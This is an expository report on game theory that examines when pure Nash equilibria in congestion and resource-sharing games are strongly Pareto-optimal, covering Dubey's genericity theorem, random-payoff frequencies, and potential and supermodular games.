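# When a Pure Nash Equilibrium Is Strongly Pareto-Optimal in Resource-Sharing Games

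## What it means for an equilibrium to be Pareto-optimal

A pure Nash equilibrium is a combination of definite choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A combination is strongly Pareto-optimal if no other combination would make some player better off and none worse off. Neither property implies the other, since an equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another combination would, and a player can sometimes gain by changing its choice in a strongly Pareto-optimal combination.

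A driver who joins a busy road slows everyone on it but bears only their own delay. Boats on a fishing ground and data flows on a network link affect each other in much the same way. Because users ignore most of the harm they do to others, they tend to overuse the resource, sometimes so much that all of them would prefer a different arrangement. This does not happen in every game, and researchers in economics and computer science have studied which features of a game prevent it.

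### Games, equilibria and dominated outcomes

A game has a finite set of players $N=\{1,\dots,n\}$. Player $i$ has a set $S_i$ of strategies, the choices open to it. A profile $s=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$ lists one strategy for each player, and $S$ is the set of all profiles. The payoff $u_i(s)$ is the number that player $i$ wants to make as large as possible. Where the matter is delay or expense it is more natural to work with a cost $c_i(s)$, which the player wants to make small; setting $u_i=-c_i$ turns one into the other. Writing $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except $i$, a profile $s$ is a pure Nash equilibrium if

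$$u_i(s)\ \ge\ u_i(t_i,s_{-i})\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every } t_i\in S_i .$$

In a pure equilibrium, no player randomises. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game only if players may randomise, and Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2005) note in *Pure Nash Equilibria* that a pure equilibrium need not exist. For example, if one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, one of them always has a reason to turn their coin over.

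A profile $t$ dominates $s$ if $u_i(t)\ge u_i(s)$ for every player $i$ and $u_j(t)>u_j(s)$ for at least one player $j$. A profile $s$ is strongly Pareto-optimal if no profile dominates it, and weakly Pareto-optimal if no profile $t$ gives $u_i(t)>u_i(s)$ for every player $i$. Every strongly Pareto-optimal profile is also weakly Pareto-optimal, because a profile that makes every player strictly better off dominates the original.

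The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case of an equilibrium that fails both tests. In the tables below the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Mutual cooperation Pareto-dominates it, and it is the only profile in the table that is not strongly Pareto-optimal. The lecture notes *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* extend the game to $n$ players, where each cooperator gives 2 to every other player and forgoes 1. The payoffs total $n$ in equilibrium and $2n(n-1)$ if everyone cooperates, which is 10 and 180 with ten players.

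In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone.

| | Stag | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Rabbit** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt the stag and also for both to hunt rabbits, because a player who hunts the stag alone catches nothing. The stag equilibrium Pareto-dominates the rabbit one. A theorem that some equilibrium of a game is strongly Pareto-optimal is therefore weaker than a theorem that all of them are, since it doesn't rule out the players ending up in a dominated equilibrium.

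For a game whose only equilibrium is efficient, take the prisoner's dilemma and delete the 2 that each player receives when the other cooperates:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, but it now gives each player their highest payoff in the game. The amount deleted from each player's payoffs depended only on the other player's choice, so removing it changed neither player's incentives. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) calls this part of a game's payoffs the nonstrategic component and proves that it has no effect on the equilibria. For any game, there is another game with the same incentives in which every player gets zero at every pure equilibrium. The players' incentives to deviate therefore determine a game's equilibria but not whether those equilibria are Pareto-optimal.

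### Congestion games, and the gap between weak and strong

The usual model of a shared resource is the congestion game. Hoefer and Skopalik, in *On the Complexity of Pareto-optimal Nash and Strong Equilibria*, define it by a set $E$ of resources, a collection of permitted subsets of $E$ for each player to choose from, and a delay function $d_e$ for each resource. The load $\ell_e(s)$ is the number of players whose chosen subset contains $e$, and the list of all the loads is the load profile. A player's cost is the total delay on what it uses:

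$$c_i(s)=\sum_{e\in s_i} d_e\big(\ell_e(s)\big).$$

For drivers, the resources are stretches of road and the permitted subsets are routes. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every congestion game has a pure Nash equilibrium. His proof uses a potential function, a single function of the profile that improves whenever one player improves its own payoff.

Congestion makes the difference between weak and strong Pareto-optimality matter in practice. Suppose two players each pick one of two resources, A and B. Player 1 has a cost of 1 when alone on either resource. Player 2 has a cost of 1 when alone on A and 2 when alone on B. If they share a resource, each has a cost of 3. Because the players can have different costs for the same resource at the same load, this is a congestion game with player-specific costs, which slightly extends the definition above. The table shows costs, so smaller is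 better.

| | Player 2 on A | Player 2 on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 on A** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 on B** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Suppose player 1 is on A and player 2 is on B. This profile is an equilibrium because either player's cost would rise to 3 if that player moved alone. It is also weakly Pareto-optimal, because player 1 already has the lowest cost in the table and so no profile can make both players strictly better off. But it is not strongly Pareto-optimal, because if the players swapped places, player 2's cost would fall from 2 to 1 and player 1's would stay the same. The swapped profile is strongly Pareto-optimal and is also an equilibrium. Both profiles have one player on each resource, so the load profile alone does not determine whether an equilibrium of this game is strongly Pareto-optimal.

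In that example, a player who moves alone is strictly worse off. *On the quality and complexity of Pareto equilibria* (Epstein and Kleiman, 2011) gives an example where the equilibrium fails to be Pareto-optimal because a player is indifferent to moving. Two jobs of size 2 choose between a machine of speed 1 and a machine of speed 2, and a job's cost is the total processing time on its machine. With both jobs on the fast machine, each has cost $4/2=2$. A job that moves to the slow machine also has cost $2/1=2$, so it gains nothing by moving, but its move would reduce the other job's cost to 1.

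Weak Pareto-optimality is easy to satisfy in a game with many players, because it is enough that one player already gets its best possible outcome. Gąsior and Drwal (2012), in *Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium in capacity allocation game for self-managed networks*, study a game whose players are the links of a data network, and they prove that a certain allocation is weakly Pareto-optimal just by noting that one link cannot do better. The proof would hold however badly the other links did. Epstein and Kleiman observe that it is very rare in reality for all players to prefer one outcome to another, and conclude that the strong notion is more meaningful. They also keep the weak notion, because all the players have a reason to leave a profile together if it is not even weakly Pareto-optimal.

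### Groups that deviate together

A Nash equilibrium guards against one player moving alone, and Pareto-optimality against everyone moving at once. Robert Aumann's strong equilibrium, from 1959, covers groups of every size. Write $(t_K,s_{-K})$ for the profile in which the members of a group $K$ switch to the strategies $t_K$ and everyone else stays put. Then $s$ is a strong equilibrium if there are no non-empty group $K$ and joint choice $t_K$ such that

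$$u_i(t_K,s_{-K})>u_i(s)\quad\text{for every } i\in K .$$

A super-strong equilibrium also rules out deviations that merely hurt no member. There must be no $K$ and $t_K$ with

$$u_i(t_K,s_{-K})\ge u_i(s)\ \text{ for every } i\in K,\quad\text{and}\quad u_j(t_K,s_{-K})>u_j(s)\ \text{ for some } j\in K .$$

Players outside the group may lose in either case. The definitions so far fit into one table, organized by who may move and what counts as a successful deviation.

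| Deviation ruled out | One player | All players | Any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member strictly gains | pure Nash equilibrium | weakly Pareto-optimal | strong equilibrium |
| One member gains, no member loses | pure Nash equilibrium | strongly Pareto-optimal | super-strong equilibrium |

Every strong equilibrium is therefore a weakly Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium, and every super-strong equilibrium is a strongly Pareto-optimal one. But a strong equilibrium need not be strongly Pareto-optimal. Both dominated equilibria above, the one on A and B and the one with two jobs on the fast machine, are strong equilibria.

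*The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) uses the name "super Nash equilibrium" for a strong equilibrium that is also strongly Pareto-optimal. This is a weaker condition than being a super-strong equilibrium. Suppose player 1 chooses whether to press a button, and players 2 and 3 have nothing to choose. Pressing gives payoffs (0, 1, 0) and not pressing gives (0, 0, 1). Both profiles are strong equilibria because player 1 never strictly gains by changing, and both are strongly Pareto-optimal because any change hurts player 2 or player 3. But neither is super-strong, because player 1 can always form a coalition with whichever of the other two gets 0 and switch, which raises that player's payoff and leaves player 1's unchanged. Games often have no super-strong equilibrium, though some games where each player picks one resource do.

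### The same words for different things

Terminology for Pareto-optimality varies between papers. Gąsior and Drwal use "Pareto-optimal" for the weak notion and "strongly Pareto-optimal" for the strong one. Hoefer and Skopalik's "Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium" is also weak, so their results about it do not automatically carry over to strong Pareto-optimality. For the strong notion, Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2009), in *Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property*, use "strictly Pareto efficient", and Epstein and Kleiman use "strictly Pareto optimal". These terms can mislead because the definition with strict inequalities for everyone is the weak one. Epstein and Kleiman's printed formula also has a strict inequality where a weak inequality belongs, and it matches their description in words only when there are two players.

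*The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (2019) departs further by using "Pareto-Optimal" for the strong notion. It uses "Strongly Pareto-Optimal" to mean that no change of profile strictly benefits all the players who changed strategy, which amounts to strong equilibrium.

Gottlob and colleagues define a "Pareto Nash equilibrium" as a pure Nash equilibrium for which no other pure Nash equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies because it is the only pure equilibrium. Every finite game with a pure equilibrium has a Pareto Nash equilibrium, since no other pure equilibrium can give every player more than the one with the largest sum of payoffs. An existence theorem for these equilibria therefore doesn't show whether all players could do better at an outcome that isn't an equilibrium.

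Randomised profiles raise a similar problem. *Pay or Play* (2013) separates efficiency against all profiles from efficiency "with respect to pure deviations", and the two can come apart:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |

(Top, Left) is an equilibrium that no other cell dominates. But if the column player chose Right and the row player chose a row by tossing a fair coin, each would have an expected payoff of 2. Unless stated otherwise, this report compares equilibria only with outcomes in which no player randomizes, so (Top, Left) counts as strongly Pareto-optimal.

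### Two ways to prove strong Pareto-optimality

Checking a profile against every other one is hopeless in a large game. Most proofs take one of two shortcuts.

The more familiar sufficient condition for strong Pareto-optimality uses a weighted sum. Let each player $i$ have a weight $w_i>0$, and suppose that $s$ maximises $\sum_i w_i u_i$ over all profiles. If some $t$ dominated $s$, every term of the sum would be at least as large at $t$ and one would be strictly larger, so the sum would be larger at $t$. This contradicts the choice of $s$, so $s$ is strongly Pareto-optimal. The weights must all be positive. If player 2 has weight zero in the game with resources A and B, the dominated equilibrium becomes a maximiser, since only player 1's cost counts. Weights that are non-negative and not all zero still guarantee weak Pareto-optimality.

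One can also satisfy the players one after another. Let $M_1$ be the set of profiles that give player 1 its highest payoff, $M_2$ the set of profiles in $M_1$ that are best for player 2, and so on down to $M_n$. Any $s$ in $M_n$ is strongly Pareto-optimal. Suppose that $t$ dominates $s$. Then player 1 gets at least as much at $t$ as at $s$, but $s$ already gives it the maximum, so the two payoffs are equal and $t$ lies in $M_1$. The same argument applies to player 2 within $M_1$, then to player 3 within $M_2$, and so on, so every player gets the same at $t$ as at $s$. This contradicts the assumption that $t$ dominates $s$. The players can be taken in any order. In the game with A and B, starting with player 1 leaves the two profiles where the players are apart, and choosing the better of these for player 2 leaves the efficient one. Gąsior and Drwal's proof of strong Pareto-optimality in their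 network game has the same structure, with the links taken in the order in which they fill up.

Neither argument shows that the profile is an equilibrium, which must be proved separately. In the prisoner's dilemma, maximizing the row player's payoff and then the column player's selects the profile where the row player defects and the column player cooperates. This is not an equilibrium, because the column player would do better by defecting.

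Some strongly Pareto-optimal profiles arise in neither of these ways, such as (Top, Left) in the last table. Its weighted sum is $w_1+w_2$, but the better of (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Right) has $4\max(w_1,w_2)$, which is always larger. Taking the players in turn also leads to one of those two cells. *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (2021) mentions a characterisation of Pareto optima by Che and colleagues (2020) that combines the two methods by maximising welfare in sequence. That characterisation must require some condition on the attainable payoffs, because in this game the first round of any such sequence eliminates (Top, Left).

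### Why an efficient outcome need not maximise welfare

Social welfare is the sum of the utilities of some stated set of parties. When those parties are the players, the weighted-sum argument with all weights equal to 1 shows that a profile of maximal welfare is strongly Pareto-optimal. The converse fails, and it can fail badly even for an equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* has a game in which $n$ players decide whether to use a common resource. Anyone who stays out gets 0.1, and with $m$ users each user gets $1.1-0.1m$. For $n=10$:

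| Users | Payoff per user | Payoff per non-user | Players' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | none | 1.0 |

The equilibria are the profiles with nine or ten users. With ten, everyone gets 0.1, and the equilibrium is only weakly Pareto-optimal because if any one player left, the other nine would gain and the one who left would be no worse off. With nine users, the equilibrium is strongly Pareto-optimal. A profile that dominated it would have to keep all nine current users, since leaving would cut their payoff to 0.1, and with nine or more users none of them can get above 0.2. Even so, welfare is little more than half of what five users would produce. Going from nine users to five would raise welfare by giving 0.4 more to each of the five who remain and taking 0.1 from each of the four who leave, but it is not a Pareto improvement because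 those four lose.

Pareto optimality requires only an ordering of each player's payoffs, while maximizing their sum requires a common scale. *A comparison of the notions of optimality in soft constraints* (2008) defines both equilibrium and Pareto efficiency for payoffs taken from any ordered set, where adding two payoffs may have no meaning. Multiplying the row player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by ten leaves the equilibrium and the strongly Pareto-optimal profiles unchanged. However, the profile with the largest sum changes from mutual cooperation, which now totals 22, to the one where the row player defects and the column player cooperates, which totals 30.

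It also matters whose utilities are summed. When $n$ competing firms choose how much to produce, with unit cost $c$ and a price that starts at $a$ and falls in proportion to total output, *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* derives an equilibrium price of $(a+nc)/(n+1)$. The firms' joint profit is greatest at the higher price $(a+c)/2$, so the equilibrium is inefficient for them, but it benefits their customers, who are not players. Gąsior and Drwal treat the links in a network as the players but measure the welfare of the data flows. In the simplest version of their game, summing the links' payoffs would count each flow once for every link it crosses, and the allocation that maximises this sum need not maximise the total welfare of the flows.

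## Why equilibria with smooth payoffs are usually inefficient

Users of a shared resource often choose how much of it to take. Suppose that $n$ users share a resource, that user $i$ takes an amount $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and that $X=x_1+\dots+x_n$ is their total use. Each unit is worth $1-X$ to the user who takes it, so user $i$ earns

$$u_i(x)=x_i(1-X).$$

The competing firms of the previous section play this same game if the price starts at 1 and production costs nothing.

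When user $i$ takes slightly more, its payoff changes at the rate $1-X-x_i$. It earns $1-X$ on the extra unit, but the extra unit also lowers the value of the $x_i$ units it already takes. In equilibrium this rate is zero for every user, so every user takes $1-X$. Calling this amount $x$ gives $x=1-nx$, so $x=1/(n+1)$ and each user's payoff is $1/(n+1)^2$.

Together the users earn $X(1-X)$, which is largest at $X=1/2$. If they held total use to $1/2$ and split it equally, each would earn $1/(4n)$. With two users, each would earn $1/8$, compared with $1/9$ in equilibrium. With ten, each would earn $1/40$, about three times the equilibrium payoff of $1/121$. As the number of users grows, total use in equilibrium approaches 1 and their joint earnings approach zero, although joint earnings of $1/4$ remain possible. Charging for use can change this, but there are no payments here.

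The equilibrium is easy to improve on. If two users each take $1/3$ and one of them cuts back by 0.01, that user's payoff falls by 0.0001 and the other's rises by 0.0033. If both cut back by 0.01, each gains about 0.0031.

### The first-order argument

The same thing happens in most games with smooth payoffs. Suppose each player chooses a number from an interval, and at equilibrium nobody's choice is at an endpoint. Each player's payoff then has zero slope in their own choice, since otherwise a small move one way or the other would raise it. So a player who makes a small change loses an amount proportional to the square of the change. The effect on the other players is usually proportional to the change itself, which is much larger when the change is small.

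With two players, if each player's choice has some first-order effect on the other's payoff, both can gain by each moving slightly in the direction that helps the other.

With three or more players, a change that helps one player may hurt another. Let $A$ be the matrix of $a_{ij}=\partial u_i/\partial x_j$, the effect of player $j$'s choice on player $i$'s payoff. If the players change their choices by small amounts $v=(v_1,\dots,v_n)$, their payoffs change by approximately $Av$. At an interior equilibrium, the diagonal of $A$ is zero. If the rows of $A$ are linearly independent, the players can produce any combination of small payoff changes, including one in which everyone gains. The equilibrium is then not even weakly Pareto-optimal.

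In the resource game, every off-diagonal entry of $A$ is $-1/(n+1)$ and the rows are independent. In other games, the rows can be dependent even when the players affect each other a great deal. In a zero-sum game, for example, the payoffs always add up to zero, so the rows of $A$ also add up to zero, and no joint change can help everyone. But dependence requires the entries of $A$ to satisfy an exact equation, and a slight change in the payoffs will normally break it.

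### Dubey's theorem

Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, made this argument into a theorem, and published it in a journal in 1986. Each player's strategy set is a simplex: an interval, a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The vertices of an interval are its two ends. The payoffs are twice continuously differentiable functions of the whole profile, and two games count as close if their payoffs, first derivatives and second derivatives are close everywhere. There is then an open dense set of games such that, for every game in the set:

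- (a) the number of Nash equilibria is finite;
- (b) if an equilibrium is efficient, at least one player is at a vertex of their strategy set;
- (c) if an equilibrium is strong, at most one player is not at a vertex.

Dubey uses "efficient" to mean strongly Pareto-optimal and "strong" to mean what the previous section called super-strong. The theorem also covers weakly Pareto-optimal equilibria and ordinary strong equilibria, because its proof rules out an equilibrium by finding a change that strictly benefits every member of a group.

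A property is generic, in Dubey's sense, if it holds on an open dense set of games. Dense means that an arbitrarily small change to the payoffs of any game can produce a game in the set. Open means that sufficiently small changes to a game in the set leave it there. An open dense set can still have a low probability. For example, open intervals with a total length below 0.001 can cover every fraction between 0 and 1, and together they form an open dense set that misses almost all the numbers between 0 and 1. So the theorem shows that efficient interior equilibria are fragile, but it doesn't assign a probability to them.

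The proof compares the number of conditions with the number of coordinates in a profile. Suppose each player chooses from an interval, so a profile has $n$ coordinates. An interior equilibrium must satisfy $n$ conditions, one for each zero on the diagonal of $A$, and Pareto-optimality adds at least one more, that the rows of $A$ are linearly dependent. Typically, $n$ conditions on $n$ coordinates have isolated solutions, and $n+1$ conditions have none. With two players, for example, the equilibrium conditions typically define two curves in a plane that cross at isolated points, and a third curve typically misses all of those points. If it does pass through one, a slight shift of the curve separates them.

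Transversality theorems from differential topology make "typically" precise, provided that changing the game can change the derivatives in every direction. Dubey checks this condition by adding a small linear function $t\sum_j y_{ij}x_j$ to each player $i$'s payoff. This changes $a_{ij}$ by $ty_{ij}$, and the numbers $y_{ij}$ can be chosen freely. The equilibria are then isolated, and because the strategy sets are closed and bounded, there are only finitely many.

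We handle vertices by fixing the choices of the players who are at one and considering the game among the rest. If at least two players remain, the same count shows that, generically, they can all gain by changing their choices together. This proves (c), and (b) is the special case where no player is at a vertex.

A two-player example that Dubey credits to J. D. Rogawski shows all of this. Player 1 chooses the horizontal coordinate of a point in the unit square, and player 2 chooses the vertical one. Each has an ideal point and receives a payoff equal to minus the squared distance from it. Suppose these ideal points are $(0.2, 0.8)$ for player 1 and $(0.6, 0.4)$ for player 2. Each player sets their own coordinate to its ideal value, so the equilibrium is $(0.2, 0.4)$, where each gets $-0.16$. Both would do better halfway between the ideal points, at $(0.4, 0.6)$, where each gets $-0.08$.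 When both ideal points are inside the square, the Pareto-optimal points are those on the segment between them. The equilibrium lies on that segment only if the ideal points share a coordinate, and a slight change in either point can move it off.

If the ideal points are instead to the left of the square, at $(-0.5, 0.3)$ and $(-0.2, 0.7)$, player 1 goes as far left as possible and player 2 chooses 0.7. The equilibrium $(0, 0.7)$ is player 2's favorite point in the square, so no other point dominates it. This remains true if the ideal points move a little, so this is a robust example of an efficient equilibrium with one player at a vertex.

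### Corners, kinks and special payoffs

The theorem leaves three ways for an equilibrium to be efficient. One is for some player to be at a corner, as in the last example. In the resource game with two users, suppose a quota limits each user to $q$. If $q$ is below $1/3$, each user takes $q$ and would like to take more. For $q\le 1/4$, the outcome is strongly Pareto-optimal because the users' joint earnings rise with total use until it reaches $1/2$. With $q=0.3$, however, each user earns 0.12, which is still less than $1/8$. Both users are at a vertex in this case too, so the condition in (b) is necessary but not sufficient.

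An equilibrium can also be efficient if payoffs have kinks. If a player's payoff has a sharp peak, moving off the peak in either direction causes a first-order loss, which can outweigh what the players would gain from each other's moves. Such payoffs arise when links divide their capacity among data flows.

The last possibility is that the payoffs are special. If no player's choice affects anyone else's payoff, every equilibrium is strongly Pareto-optimal, and the slightest external effect generally ends this. How much efficiency is then lost is a separate matter, on which the theorem is silent. Let two users earn $x_i(1-x_i-\delta x_j)$, so that $\delta=0$ means no interaction and $\delta=1$ gives back the resource game. Each takes $1/(2+\delta)$ in equilibrium, and the best equal split would pay them more by a factor of

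$$\frac{(2+\delta)^2}{4(1+\delta)}=1+\frac{\delta^2}{4(1+\delta)}.$$

At $\delta=1$ the gain is 12.5%. At $\delta=0.01$ it is about 0.0025%, so the equilibrium is inefficient but hardly anyone would care.

Special payoffs also aren't necessarily rare in practice, because a researcher who studies a particular kind of game, such as congestion games, isn't drawing from the space of all smooth games. Dubey (1978) points out in *Finiteness and Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, an earlier version of the paper, that an interesting class of games can form a thin subset of the whole space. We then can't infer what is generic within the class from what is generic in the whole space, or the reverse, so each class needs its own proof. Dubey reports that inefficiency is also generic in one class, games that arise from markets.

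### Finite games with random payoffs

Finite games with mixed strategies form another such class. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's $m$ actions, so the player's strategies form a simplex whose vertices are the pure strategies. Dubey proves that for an open dense set of payoffs, at least one player uses a pure strategy in any efficient equilibrium, and every player does in any strong equilibrium. An equilibrium in which everyone randomises is therefore generically inefficient. The theorem does not restrict pure equilibria, since every player is then at a vertex.

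Pure equilibria of finite games can be robustly efficient or robustly inefficient. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection remains the only equilibrium, and remains dominated, after a small change to the payoffs. In the version of the game where mutual defection gives both players their highest payoff, a slight adjustment to the payoffs can remove any ties, and the equilibrium is then efficient in all nearby games. Since neither efficiency nor inefficiency is generic, it makes sense to ask how common each is.

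Joel Cohen answered this in 1998 for games with random payoffs. *How Often Should One Cooperate?* (Taylor, 2010) restates the model and its main results. There are $n$ players, and player $p$ has $m_p$ actions. Each player's payoff at each profile is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. Only the ranking of payoffs matters here, so one can assume the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1.

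In a game with two players and two actions each, suppose that (Top, Left) is an equilibrium. Only (Bottom, Right) can dominate it, because at (Bottom, Left) and (Top, Right) the player who moved is worse off. The row player's equilibrium payoff is the larger of two independent draws, and their payoff at (Bottom, Right) is a third. Each of the three draws is equally likely to be the largest, so the third exceeds the other two with probability $1/3$. The same holds independently for the column player, so the equilibrium is dominated with probability $1/3\times1/3=1/9$.

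Only one in sixteen of these dominated equilibria comes from a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would want to leave the better cell. This requires each player's one remaining payoff to be the highest of that player's four, which has probability $1/4$ for each player. In nine out of sixteen, the better cell is itself an equilibrium, as in the stag hunt, and in the other six exactly one player would want to leave it.

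The general case works the same way. Suppose that a given profile is an equilibrium and that player $p$ gets $x_p$ there. This is the largest of $m_p$ uniform draws, so its density is $m_px_p^{m_p-1}$. The profiles that one player can reach alone cannot dominate the equilibrium. The number of profiles left is

$$M=\prod_p m_p-\sum_p m_p+n-1,$$

and their payoffs are fresh draws. Each of them dominates the equilibrium with probability $\prod_p(1-x_p)$, so the chance that none does is

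$$\int_{[0,1]^n}\Big(1-\prod_p(1-x_p)\Big)^{M}\ \prod_p m_p x_p^{m_p-1}\,dx_p .$$

This is Cohen's formula as Taylor gives it. With two players and two actions it equals $8/9$, which agrees with the direct argument. Some other values follow from it:

| Players | Actions each | Chance that a pure equilibrium is dominated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 3 | 19.9% |
| 2 | very many | 40.4% |
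| 3 | 2 | 12.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 10.5% |
| 10 | 2 | under 1.8% |

For the third row, let both players have $m$ actions. When $m$ is large, each player's equilibrium payoff is close to 1, and we can write the two shortfalls as $a/m$ and $b/m$, where $a$ and $b$ behave like independent exponential variables with mean 1. Any one of the roughly $m^2$ other profiles dominates the equilibrium with probability $ab/m^2$, so the chance that none does tends to $e^{-ab}$. Averaging over $a$ and $b$ gives

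$$\int_0^\infty \frac{e^{-a}}{1+a}\,da\approx 0.596 .$$

With more players, the exponent is a product of more such variables, still with mean 1. Since $e^{-z}$ is a convex function of $z$, its average is at least its value at the mean, $1/e$. This explains why, as Taylor reports, the chance of domination has a limit of at most $1-1/e$, or about 63%, as the number of actions grows and the number of players stays fixed.

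Adding players while keeping the number of actions fixed eventually has the opposite effect. The average of $1-x_p$ is $1/(m+1)$ when each player has $m$ actions, so the expected number of profiles that dominate a given equilibrium is $M/(m+1)^n$. This is less than $(m/(m+1))^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. Each new player multiplies the number of profiles by $m$ but divides the chance that a given alternative dominates the equilibrium by $m+1$. The decline may not start immediately. With two actions each, the chance of domination rises slightly from two players to three before it falls.

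All these figures assume that the profile is an equilibrium. Each profile is an equilibrium with probability $1/\prod_p m_p$, so a random game has one pure equilibrium on average, but many games have none. Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *Pure ε-equilibrium in random games*, cite the known result that the probability of having at least one tends to $1-1/e\approx0.63$ as the number of players grows. They prove that this probability tends to 1 if players ignore gains of up to some fixed $\varepsilon>0$, however small.

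Pure equilibria in large random games can also have considerably lower welfare than the optimum, even when they are almost certain to be Pareto-optimal. *Efficiency of Equilibria in Games with Random Payoffs* (Quattropani and Scarsini, 2020) studies the players' average payoff when each has two actions and the number of players grows. Without ties, the average at any pure equilibrium converges to the expected value of the larger of two payoff draws. The highest average at any profile converges to a larger number, which the paper characterises using large deviations theory. For payoffs uniform between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give about 0.67 in equilibrium and 0.82 at the optimum.

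Cohen's frequencies aren't estimates for shared resources. With independent payoffs, a switch that benefits one player is as likely to help any other player as to hurt them, whereas a user who takes more of a congested resource hurts everyone else who uses it. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2024), in *Best-response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, remark that it is unclear what the natural probability measure on games would be, and they vary the usual one. In their two-player model, the second player's payoff at each profile equals the first player's with probability $p$ and is an independent draw otherwise. With $m$ actions each, the expected number of pure equilibria is

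$$p\,\frac{m^2}{2m-1}+(1-p).$$

With ten actions each, the expected number of pure equilibria rises from 1 when the players' payoffs are independent to about 5.3 when they are identical. When payoffs are identical, only the profile with the highest payoff is Pareto-optimal, and it is one of several equilibria. Taylor gives the probability that a pure equilibrium of such a game is undominated as $(2m-1)/m^2$ with $m$ actions each, which is 19% for ten actions, compared with 100% in a zero-sum game. Identical payoffs therefore guarantee that an efficient equilibrium exists but make a typical equilibrium more likely to be dominated.

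## When common interests, positive spillovers or payoff-only effects make equilibria efficient

Dubey's theorem does not rule out efficient equilibria in games whose payoffs have a special structure. Some structures make every pure equilibrium strongly Pareto-optimal, while others do this for only one equilibrium or for none.

| Structure of the game | Is there a pure equilibrium? | Which equilibria are strongly Pareto-optimal? |
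|---|---|---|
| Payoffs always add up to the same total | Not always | All |
| All players have the same payoff | Yes, in a finite game | The best one, but perhaps no others |
| A potential function exists | Yes, in a finite game | Possibly none |
| Raising an action never hurts the others or makes them less willing to raise theirs | Yes, under mild conditions | Possibly none |
| Participants swap data one for one | Yes | The largest one, but perhaps no others |
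| Players affect each other only through their payoffs, within limits | Yes, under mild conditions | All |

### Zero-sum and common-interest games

In a zero-sum game the payoffs add up to zero at every profile, so one player can gain only if another loses. Every profile is therefore strongly Pareto-optimal, including every equilibrium. This gives little reason to prefer an equilibrium, since even the profiles where players make their worst choices are strongly Pareto-optimal. A zero-sum game may also have no pure equilibrium, as in the coin-matching game of the first section.

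In a common-interest game all players have the same payoff function. A profile that maximises it is a super-strong equilibrium, because no change by any group can make anyone better off. Other equilibria may be worse. Suppose two people who want to meet get 2 each if both go to the station, 1 each if both go to the park and 0 if they miss each other. Meeting at the park is an equilibrium, since a person who went to the station alone would get 0. The same conclusions hold if the players rank all profiles in the same order but measure their payoffs on different scales, as when partners divide a firm's profit in fixed proportions.

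### Potential functions

An exact potential function $P$ changes by the same amount as the payoff of any player who moves alone:

$$P(t_i,s_{-i})-P(s)=u_i(t_i,s_{-i})-u_i(s).$$

In a finite game, $P$ has a maximum, and no player can gain by deviating alone from it, so the game has a pure equilibrium. If some players have infinitely many strategies, $P$ may have no maximum. *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games* (Voorneveld, 1996) treats that case.

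The equilibrium may still be inefficient. In the prisoner's dilemma, let $P$ be the number of players who defect. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting always gains 1, and $P$ also rises by 1, so $P$ is a potential function. $P$ is largest when both players defect, but both would be better off if they both cooperated.

To see how this can happen, note that $u_i-P$ stays the same when player $i$ changes strategy. We can therefore write

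$$u_i(s)=P(s)+h_i(s_{-i}),$$

where the second term depends only on the other players' choices. If every $h_i$ were zero, this would be a common-interest game, and the maximum of $P$ would be efficient. In the prisoner's dilemma $h_i$ is 2 if the other player cooperates and $-1$ if they defect. Defecting raises $P$ by 1 but lowers the other player's $h_i$ by 3.

The resource game of the previous section, where user $i$ earns $x_i(1-X)$, also has a potential:

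$$P(x)=X-\tfrac12\Big(X^2+\sum_i x_i^2\Big).$$

The users' welfare is $X-X^2$. When many users take equal amounts, the sum of squares is small, so the congestion term in $P$ is only about half as large as the one in welfare. $P$ is greatest at $X=n/(n+1)$, whereas welfare is greatest at $X=1/2$.

### Supermodular games with positive spillovers

Suppose each player's action is a number, such as an amount of effort. The game is supermodular if a player's gain from raising its own action never falls when the others raise theirs. In symbols, for any actions $a<b$ of player $i$, the difference $u_i(b,x_{-i})-u_i(a,x_{-i})$ never falls when the others raise their actions. The game has positive spillovers if raising one player's action never hurts another player. The stag hunt has both properties if we treat hunting the stag as the higher action.

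Donald Topkis proved in 1979 that supermodular games have pure equilibria, including a largest one in which every player's action is at least as high as in any other equilibrium. The usual conditions are closed and bounded action sets and continuous payoffs. Starting everyone at their highest action and repeatedly moving them to their highest best response leads to the largest equilibrium. As the others lower their actions, a player's highest best response also comes down, but never below that player's action in any equilibrium.

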